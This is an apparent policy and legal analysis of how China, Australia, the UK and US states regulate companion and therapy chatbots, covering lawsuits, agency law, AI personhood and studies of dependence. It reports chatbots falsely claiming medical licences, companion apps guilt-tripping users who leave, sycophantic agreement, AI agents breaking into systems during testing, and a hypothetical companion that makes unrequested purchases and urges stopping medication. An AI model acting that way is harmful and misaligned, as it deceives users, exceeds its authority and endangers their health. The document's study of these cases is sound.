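China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like interactive AI services in December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that interact emotionally with users through text, images, audio or video. A service did not have to remember anything or be able to generate pornography to be covered.

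The final measures appear to date from April 2026 and to have taken effect on July 15. They seem to narrow the definition to *continuing* emotional interaction, leaving out customer service, work assistants and study tools that don't offer it. A study tool could therefore lose its exemption if it began offering such interaction.

The draft addressed dependence directly. Companies could not make it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or make them addicted. They had to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The service had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and it could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. A character that begged users not to say goodbye would probably have conflicted with these rules.

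The draft required two levels of response to emotional distress. If the company detected a serious risk to a user's life or health, the chatbot had to offer comfort, encourage the user to seek help and provide a way to reach professional support. If the user explicitly spoke of killing or harming themselves, a human had to take over the conversation and the company had to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

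The draft required minors to have a guardian's consent to use emotional companions. Companies also had to offer a mode for minors, with time limits and regular reminders that the companion wasn't real. Guardians could receive safety alerts, see summaries of a child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Companies had to try to identify minors even when users hadn't stated their age. The final measures appear to be stricter, banning virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors even with a guardian's consent.

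These rules are also part of China's system of political censorship. The draft prohibited content that endangered national security or harmed the national interest, as well as content that encouraged suicide or emotionally manipulated users.

### The same night in three countries

Suppose Dana and Luis, both 16, live in Sydney. Each tells a chatbot that they would rather not be alive, and each gets sympathy but no crisis referral.

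Luis's role-play app is in Tier 1 for sexual material if there is a high risk that children will use it to generate that material. The company must then check his age and keep him away from the material, but it could still offer him a non-sexual version of the same girlfriend. The chatbot's reply that night isn't restricted material, because it doesn't encourage or explain self-harm. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said that the codes require companion chatbots to provide appropriate crisis and mental health information, according to Medianet (2026). But Schedule 6 only requires Tier 1 services to set up a place for safety information that includes how to contact counselling services. A page in the help menu might meet that requirement, and Luis might never open it.

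Dana's homework assistant may have no duties under this code. If its filters reduce the risk of restricted material to almost nothing, it isn't a high impact service, no matter how much Dana depends on it.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act covers Luis's app if users publish characters for each other. The app's maker must then protect him from content that promotes suicide, but a sympathetic reply doesn't promote it. The Act may cover Dana's assistant when it searches the web for the boiling point of ethanol, but not when it answers her message about not wanting to live. The new power over illegal content wouldn't change this, because an inadequate reply isn't illegal.

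In Shanghai, the company apparently couldn't have offered Luis a virtual girlfriend. If he had got past its checks, the draft would at least have required the reply to encourage him to seek help and tell him where to find it. His sentence might not have been explicit enough to require a human to take over. Dana's assistant is harder to classify. Its maker would call it a study tool, but a court or regulator could reasonably see several months of nightly conversations about her parents as continuing emotional interaction. Of the three countries, China comes closest to requiring the crisis referral that both teenagers needed.

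### Controlling content, access or the relationship

Fraser and colleagues distinguish "locks and blocks", which restrict who can use a chatbot and what it can generate, from relational measures, which address the user's relationship with the chatbot. They consider Australia strong on locks and blocks but note that its code contains few explicit relational measures. They suggest that eSafety could add some through guidance on risk assessments, for instance by asking companies to plan how they would direct a distressed user to safer support.

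Controlling content is the easiest approach to enforce because a regulator can send a chatbot thousands of test messages and count the forbidden replies. But these tests won't detect a harmful relationship in which each reply is harmless on its own, such as a year of sympathetic messages to a teenager who has stopped seeing friends.

Controlling access doesn't require anyone to decide which replies are harmful, and it can protect children from risks not yet identified. But it also denies those children the benefits, and it does nothing for users over 18. An access rule that applies only to companion apps would not cover Dana's assistant.

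Rules about the relationship can protect Dana and lonely adults as well, but some of these rules depend on the company noticing that something is wrong. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* tested six models on signs of depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, and compared their replies with standards set by mental health support workers. When all the signs came in one message, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standards in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the same signs were spread over a long everyday conversation, they met them in only 3% to 6%. Two Claude models did much better, at 59% to 87%, so the task is possible. But a legal duty to detect distress or dependence would currently protect users of some chatbots far more than others.

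Assessing dependence, as the Chinese draft demanded, also requires surveillance, because a company has to analyse every user's private conversations, including those of the many users who are fine. These records would be sensitive anywhere, especially in a country whose government censors political speech. Some relational rules avoid this problem, because a company doesn't have to assess anyone's state of mind to limit a chatbot's memory, suggest a break after two hours or stop its characters from pleading with users to stay. But to refer Dana to a crisis service, the system has to recognise what she has written.

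## When a chatbot is treated as a professional or an agent

If Dana had told a licensed therapist that she would rather not be alive, the therapist would have had to assess the danger and act on it. The profession also requires confidentiality and competence, and a licensing board can end the career of a therapist who ignores these duties. Legislators who compare chatbots to therapists have mostly banned chatbots from doing therapists' work instead of giving them the same duties. Courts have also had to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent, a legal category that determines who is responsible when one person makes a promise or purchase on another's behalf.

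### Three definitions of a therapy chatbot

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and it does so without defining a chatbot. They may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as analysing session notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. Gluck and Fryc found bills based on this model in Vermont, Rhode Island, West Virginia and South Dakota, and note that some states extend the model to other licensed fields.

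Bills in Alabama and Oklahoma instead defined their scope by purpose, covering systems intentionally designed or modified to provide counselling, therapeutic support or mental health intervention.

Pennsylvania and Louisiana legislators proposed a definition based partly on the user's beliefs. It covers a system only if the system both simulates a conversation with a therapist and leads a reasonable user to believe that it is providing mental health treatment. The definition excludes scripted programs and tools that only sort patients by urgency.

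Dana's homework assistant wasn't built for therapy, so the Alabama bill wouldn't cover it. The Louisiana bill probably wouldn't either, because few teenagers would think a chemistry helper was treating them. That could change if the assistant began giving her a depression questionnaire every week. The outcome in Illinois is harder to predict, because the state's definition of therapy includes services that improve someone's mental health, which is roughly what Dana wants at midnight, but exempts peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

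Suppose a user of Luis's role-play app has created a character called Dr. Hale, who treats anxiety. The company built the app for entertainment, so a purpose-based definition might not apply unless a court decided that the user had modified the system. The definition based on users' beliefs fits Dr. Hale much better, although the company would point to its notice that characters aren't real. That definition protects users best, but a company can't be sure what a court will think a reasonable user believed.

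*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* groups Utah with Illinois and Nevada as states that prohibit independent AI therapy. Ruder's list, which omits Utah, seems more accurate, because Utah's 2025 law lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the chatbot is AI and follow rules on advertising and users' data.

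### When a chatbot is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. An app marketed as helping students feel calmer before exams is therefore probably a wellness product, but it probably becomes a device if the company says it treats anxiety disorder.

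A device maker may need the FDA's permission before selling a product, and it must control the product's quality and report serious injuries. These requirements are much closer to a profession's duties than a ban is, because they let a company offer treatment if it can show that the treatment is safe and effective.

The FDA can infer a company's intent from its advertising, the product's design and how the company distributes it. But under a 2021 rule, the agency doesn't conclude that a company intends a use merely because the company knows people use the product that way. So the maker of Dana's assistant could know that thousands of teenagers confide in it and still not be selling a medical device.

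The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, when the agency had not yet authorised any such device. In mid-2026 the committee was still considering whether these tools need review before sale, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

### Pennsylvania's case against a chatbot psychiatrist

A state can also apply its ordinary licensing law. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the state medical board asks a court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine. A state investigator had searched the Character.AI app for "psychiatry" and chosen a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told her that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie brought up depression and said that assessing whether medication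 could help was within her remit as a doctor. When he asked whether she had a Pennsylvania licence, she said yes and gave him a false licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

As Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* explains, the state relies on a decades-old Medical Practice Act. The act forbids unlicensed people from practising medicine or holding themselves out as authorised to do so. The holding-out claim is easier to prove because the court would not have to decide whether a chat about sadness is medicine. The state also doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt.

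Pennsylvania argues that the *company* practises medicine through its chatbot. The company can object that a user created Emilie and that a character's claim to be a doctor is fiction, like an actor's. That comparison is reasonable for a hospital drama, but a viewer can't ask the actor for a diagnosis and a licence number. The company's model also generated the false licence number, not the user who wrote Emilie's description.

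*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on other companies' sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. This is weaker evidence of deception than Emilie's conversation, because on some sites the reporter had to write the doctor's description first. The federal GUARD Act would ban chatbots from claiming to hold such licences.

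The state wants an injunction, not damages. No ruling on the merits appears to have followed before the company filed for bankruptcy in October.

### Did ChatGPT practise medicine?

Injured users and their families have made similar claims against OpenAI, whose chatbot had not said it was licensed. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in July, gives the most detailed account. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, had spent years seeing doctors who he felt dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he began asking ChatGPT general questions about his digestive and prostate conditions. At first it told him to consult a healthcare provider, but by his account these reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal.

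Winters uploaded laboratory results and X-rays. He alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan that kept him in a recliner. In July 2025 he told it about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was very likely not dangerous. Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

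Winters pleads the usual product claims and adds one based on licensing. Under California's doctrine of negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. Winters relies on sections 2052 and 4999.9 of the state's Business and Professions Code.

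Section 4999.9 forbids AI systems to use words that imply that they hold a healthcare licence or that a licensed human is giving the advice. Winters's claim under the section has a problem with dates, because he states that the section took effect around January 1, 2026, nearly six months after his embolism. A chatbot can also sound confident without implying that it has a licence.

Section 2052, the general ban on practising medicine without a licence, is a better basis for the claim, because a diagnosis and a personal treatment plan look a lot like medicine. OpenAI can reply that health websites also suggest diagnoses, but a website doesn't read someone's test results and tell him to stay in his chair. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

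OpenAI could also argue that the missing licence didn't injure Winters. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court refused to infer negligence from a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence, because only poor treatment could have hurt the patient. The rule never bound California's courts, and New York's legislature later changed it, but the reasoning is hard to dismiss. Nobody would blame the missing licence if ChatGPT's advice had been excellent, and Winters can prove bad advice directly.

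Several other suits make similar allegations:

- Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* alleges that ChatGPT coached him on combining drugs. His parents sued in May 2026. They also rely on California's law against AI that implies a medical licence, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports, so they face the same problem with dates as Winters.
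- A woman with epilepsy died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- A man alleges that ChatGPT's treatment advice led to a mental health crisis, as reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
- The insurer Nippon accuses ChatGPT of practising *law*. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that a woman who had settled with Nippon used ChatGPT to file 21 motions. The plaintiff here is the user's opponent, and the user may have been quite happy with the service.

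ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters's case has joined the coordinated ChatGPT litigation in San Francisco. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT practised medicine.

Winters asks for an order that would make ChatGPT refuse all diagnosis and treatment questions. This would also cut off people who can't get an appointment or whose doctors don't listen to them, which is how Winters came to rely on it. ArentFox Schiff cites a randomised Oxford study of more than 1,200 people that used older models. The chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers gave them the full details, but people who consulted them chose the right course of action less than half the time, partly because they left out symptoms. A licensing exam mostly tests knowledge, which was not the main problem. Requiring chatbots to ask follow-up questions and send urgent cases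 to a doctor would address the failure more directly than a ban.

### Agents and instruments

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is bound by what the agent does with actual or apparent authority. Because of apparent authority, a shop can't escape a sale by revealing that it had secretly told its assistant not to make one. Employers must usually pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, but not for harm they cause while on an errand of their own.

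Software can't agree to anything, owe loyalty or pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This is usually worse for a company than having an agent would be, because the company can't argue that the program was acting for its own purposes. The owner of a vending machine that keeps a customer's money can't make that argument either.

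### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada came close to making that argument about a chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the page it linked to, on the same website, ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

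Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Moffatt was entitled to rely on the chatbot without checking it against another page. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

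The airline's argument was weak even if the chatbot counted as an agent, because companies are generally responsible for what their agents tell customers. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's statements about its own prices. If ChatGPT had invented the same discount, Moffatt probably couldn't have held Air Canada to it, and a claim against OpenAI would have been harder because OpenAI doesn't sell the tickets.

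### The Ninth Circuit on who accesses a computer

The tool label can also move responsibility from a company to its user, as it did when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objected that the Assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent, and sued under the federal hacking law (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) and a similar California law. In March 2026 a trial judge blocked the Assistant from Amazon, reasoning that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

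The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court held that only a person can do so, not a tool like the Assistant, "however advanced".

The court still had to decide who was using the tool. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description, in which the Assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the user's browser sent the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and that Perplexity probably wasn't.

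This could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The court was worried about that and invoked the rule that judges should read unclear criminal laws narrowly. It also said it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents in general, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. The ruling therefore doesn't decide who pays if the Assistant buys something the user didn't want.

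Sometimes an AI agent does something that no person chose. Techdirt discusses 2026 incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Commentators mostly doubted that anyone had violated the hacking law, because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. A victim could still sue the company for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

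### Laws against AI personhood

Some states have ruled out holding an AI system itself legally responsible. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for AI, animals and features of the landscape, and North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies.

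The best reason for laws that deny AI legal personhood is accountability. If a company could shift blame to a chatbot with no money, an injured person would get no compensation. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made this argument in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), warning that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Supporters also argue that personhood belongs to humans, and that software that only imitates feelings should not gain a spouse's power over someone's money or medical care.

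Other scholars reply that legal personhood has never required a mind. Corporations can own property and be sued, and a legislature can grant some of a person's rights and duties without the rest. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Solum considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee and doubted that the lack of some human quality should settle every such question in advance. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that future systems with their own goals would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could make contracts and hold property. A legislature could also require an AI "person" to carry insurance, which would partly address the concern that it would have no money to pay damages.

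These arguments are more persuasive about future systems than about today's chatbots. Being able to sue his character would gain Luis nothing and would give the company another defendant to blame. But banning AI personhood doesn't guarantee that the company will pay. The Ohio bill, as introduced, would generally hold an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes and leave developers liable mainly for defects. The law might therefore treat a user who relied on bad advice as the responsible party.

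### A companion that writes first and spends money

Suppose Luis's aunt Marta, who is 52, pays for a companion chatbot called Theo. It remembers what she tells it and can use her credit card to buy groceries. After she hasn't written for six hours, it messages to ask whether she is still feeling low. That night, it orders a $90 herbal supplement without asking her and tells her the supplement can replace her antidepressant. She stops taking the antidepressant and ends up in hospital.

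The technology for most of this exists. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. Some of the programs run the model on a timer while the user is away. In one companion, a long silence can prompt a greeting. Another sends whatever the model writes unless the model explicitly chooses to do nothing. Assistants use the same mechanisms, but mostly for reminders and unfinished tasks.

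Theo's message makes him easier to classify as a companion in New York, whose definition requires unprompted questions about emotions. The other labels would have these effects:

| Label for Theo | What it adds | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy service | A ban, unless a licensed professional provides the therapy | The company, or a professional who misuses the AI |
| Medical device | FDA review, quality controls and injury reports | The manufacturer |
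| Unlicensed practitioner | An order to stop; perhaps a presumption of negligence | The company |
| Legal agent | Duties of loyalty and obedience | The principal, whether Marta or the company |
| Tool | No special duty | Whoever is using it, possibly Marta |
| Legal person | Debts and liabilities of its own | Theo, if the law allowed it |

Theo probably isn't a medical device if the company sells it only as a companion, but telling Marta to replace her antidepressant looks like practising medicine. The company could not easily avoid responsibility for that advice under any current legal category.

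The shop, however, can probably keep Marta's money for the purchase, because under a model law that nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviews it. If Theo were a human agent, she could argue that he had authority to buy only groceries, although the shop might answer that her saved card made him look authorised. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but it defines unauthorised use as use by another *person* without authority. Her bank could argue that a tool is not a person, so the limit doesn't apply.

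The company would cite the Ninth Circuit and argue that Marta was shopping with its tool. But two differences ought to matter. Perplexity's customers told the Assistant what to buy, whereas Marta ordered nothing, and the company set the timer that activated Theo. If Theo also contacted the shop directly from the company's servers, the company could not rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most.

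The company might argue instead that Theo made the choice himself. Some users do see their companions this way. One person Feng and colleagues interviewed had programmed her companion to wake up, but felt that what it did next was its own decision. That may be an honest description of the relationship, but it is a bad reason to excuse a company that left the choice open and connected the chatbot to a credit card.

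If the company's terms of service make Marta responsible for every purchase, they are more likely than any of these labels to shift the cost to her. A court might refuse to enforce such a term if it was unfair or if she had no practical way to prevent the purchase. Another interviewee lets her companion order takeaway food but has it ask for confirmation at the end, so the safeguard is possible. Marta's lawyers could argue that its absence was a design defect or negligence. However, a payment confirmation would not have stopped Theo from telling her to give up her antidepressant, and she would have to prove separately that the company should have prevented that advice.

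## Whether legal categories match how people use chatbots, and the proposed alternatives

A law that singles out companion chatbots works best if people who want company use companion apps, and if most of the harm happens there. The first condition doesn't seem to hold, at least for adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT for this, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship.

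*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* cites another British survey, which found that 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of them had used a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated mental health app. Companion apps may matter more to teenagers. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly.

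Knox and colleagues define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whether or not its designer intended it to. This definition fits the British surveys well, but it would be hard to use in a statute because a company would not know it had sold a companion until a customer became attached to it.

### Counting people and counting conversations

The companies' own figures make emotional use look rare. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "affective" conversations with Claude, meaning personal exchanges that people start for emotional or psychological reasons, such as counselling, companionship or romantic role-play. Of the 4,459,238 conversations in the sample (Anthropic, appendix), only 2.9% were affective, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% (Iyer, 2025, *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think*).

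These figures are compatible with the surveys, because Anthropic counted conversations and the surveys counted people. Suppose Dana, the 16-year-old with the homework assistant, has 200 conversations with it during the autumn, 40 of them about her parents' separation. If 99 other pupils also have 200 conversations each but never confide in the assistant, personal conversations make up 0.2% of the total, even though one pupil in a hundred regularly confides in it. Anthropic also left extreme usage patterns out of its study, so the study provides little information about the people most likely to be dependent.

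Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The newer category includes questions about careers and money, so the higher figure doesn't show that emotional use doubled in a year. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample.

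In the same study, an automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. In these, Claude sometimes agreed, after hearing only one side, that another person was in the wrong. Dana's conversations complaining about her parents are of this kind. Anthropic used these findings to train newer models, which were less sycophantic in its tests.

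How people use chatbots also changes over time. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slides towards emotional support and medical questions. Anthropic had earlier noticed that long coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025).

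### What OpenAI's 0.15% counts

The best-known figure about suicidal conversations with ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave a separate estimate for messages, and estimated both users and messages for two other problems. The last column of the table uses the figure of 800 million weekly users from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

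| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The two suicide figures are also based on different criteria, since only the one for messages includes implicit signs. Dana's remark that she would rather not be alive expresses a wish more than a plan, so it might count towards the share of messages but not the share of users.

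Fraser and colleagues misreport the figure as 0.15% of *interactions*. Their conclusion that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week still holds, because each of those 1.2 million people had at least one.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers considerably. If 1,000 of a million users were at risk, a detector might find 900 of them but also wrongly flag one in every thousand of the others. That would add 999 false alarms, so more than half of the people flagged would not be at risk. Some people at risk never say so explicitly, which makes an estimate too low. Outsiders can't check either company's figures without access to the conversations.

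Still, the number is large enough to matter legally. A company that publishes such an estimate can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen a suicidal teenager using an assistant it designed for homework.

### Distress that emerges gradually

OpenAI also reported that its October 2025 model met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The company said its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. But these tests focused on conversations where the danger was fairly clear, and the clinicians who graded the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

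*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* tested a harder situation in November 2026. In each of its nine scenarios, a user asks for everyday help, such as writing a reply to a friend or finding a recipe for pasta and an egg, and mentions five worrying details in passing. The researchers either put all five details in the twenty-first message or spread them over the conversation.

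Four of the six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, almost always fell short of the support workers' standards when the details were spread out. The details were the same in both versions, so the models had trouble putting them together. Even Claude Opus 5, the best model, fell short in 13% of these conversations.

The user's messages in the test followed a script and never reacted to what the chatbot said, and a 21-message conversation is much shorter than Dana's conversations over the autumn. The standards also depended on the judgement of only three support workers, and in another study, three psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated chatbots' replies. The researchers tested only general-purpose models, so they can't say whether companion apps do better or worse.

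Their results show a gap in the statutes. California and New York require a response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A pupil who mentions over several weeks that she isn't sleeping, has stopped eating lunch and no longer sees her friends may never trigger that requirement.

### Reddit posts and a walk through five apps

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They extracted 8,207 interactions from these posts and grouped the chatbots into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher. Then they compared what users wrote with six signs of behavioural addiction, including failed attempts to quit and damage to everyday life.

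Chatbots in the role of romantic partner were often associated with users managing their mood through the chatbot (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). But disruption to users' lives was more common with chatbots in the role of coach (25%) or guardian (19%). If these results are right, a law that strictly regulates virtual girlfriends but not productivity coaches could miss much of the harm.

The evidence is too weak to establish that coaches are more dangerous, though. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, and someone whose AI coach helped them revise for an exam has little reason to write about it. About 62% of the posts came from one community of Replika users. The researchers included posts from the Character.AI community only if their popularity score was above 25, which may favour dramatic stories. They also inferred the signs of addiction from the text, without examining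 anyone.

Rauh and colleagues studied the apps themselves. From a list of more than 130, they chose the five most-used apps that focused on simulating relationships and let users customise a character. A researcher followed a script in each app before and after paying for a subscription, then returned after 4 and 25 hours to see how the app responded to the absence. At least two researchers examined recordings of each stage.

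They found 87 cases of false, hidden or delayed information across the five apps. All five also had very human-like designs, but other features differed widely. Replika's character kept a diary, which suggested that it had a life while the app was closed. Linky had slot machine games and sent unprompted messages that appeared to come from real people. When users closed a chat, HiWaifu suggested similar characters. A law that treats all companion apps alike would impose the same duties on quite different products. The researchers recorded the apps' behavior but not its effects on users, so the study can't show which of these features cause harm.

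*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit that came closer to showing an effect. The audit found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, when users said goodbye, and that these tactics made people stay longer. The sixth app didn't use them, which shows that a companion app can work without them.

### What the controlled trials found

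Only an experiment can separate a chatbot's effects from the characteristics of the people who choose it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an early experiment, found that people felt less lonely after a session than before it on each day of a week-long study. This is good evidence of brief relief, but loneliness also fell over the week among people who didn't use the chatbot, perhaps because they found the researchers' daily questions supportive.

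A longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the trial had 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming four weeks later. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

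For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

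Critics of chatbots quote this result most, but the researchers didn't control how long people chatted, so loneliness may have led some participants to chat more, instead of the other way round. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The randomised comparisons gave more mixed results. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topics did, while among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. People who use a chatbot only for schoolwork may therefore still become dependent on it.

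The best evidence about particular features comes from Kirk and colleagues. They made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own lives or about British politics.

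On 100-point scales, people who used the warmer versions felt about 10 points more understood than those who used the colder ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. People initially found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging, but that gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Participants showed growing signs of attachment even as they enjoyed the chatbots less, and the month of chatting produced no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health.

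Two findings complicate the case for regulating warmth. Users were most attached to the *moderately* warm versions, so a company that toned down an extremely affectionate character might make users more attached to it. The topic of conversation also affected reliance on the chatbot more than its warmth did. Emotional conversations raised reliance by almost 9 points compared with political ones, while the warmer versions raised it by less than 3 compared with the colder ones.

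### The app, its features, the user or the time spent

These studies offer little evidence that risk depends mainly on the type of app. None of the trials directly compared a companion app with a general-purpose assistant, but the one trial of a companion app found no significant harm, while heavier ChatGPT users fared worse than lighter users. General-purpose models are also becoming more like companions. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and scores for relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

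The evidence is strongest for features, because Kirk and colleagues assigned them at random. The user matters too, since Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached grew lonelier, and people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. Time spent is a useful warning sign, but nobody has shown how much of the harm it causes.

All of this evidence concerns common, mild effects in adults. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the average age in the trial by Fang and colleagues was almost 40. The experiments are also too small to show much about suicide. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15%, a group of 2,028 people would include about three with explicit signs of suicidal intent. Legislators who want to prevent deaths like Sewell Setzer's or Adam Raine's have to rely on individual cases and on tests of how chatbots respond.

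### Rules for specific features

New York has adopted the most detailed alternative to regulating a type of app. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051 on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, which gives companies little time to prepare (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

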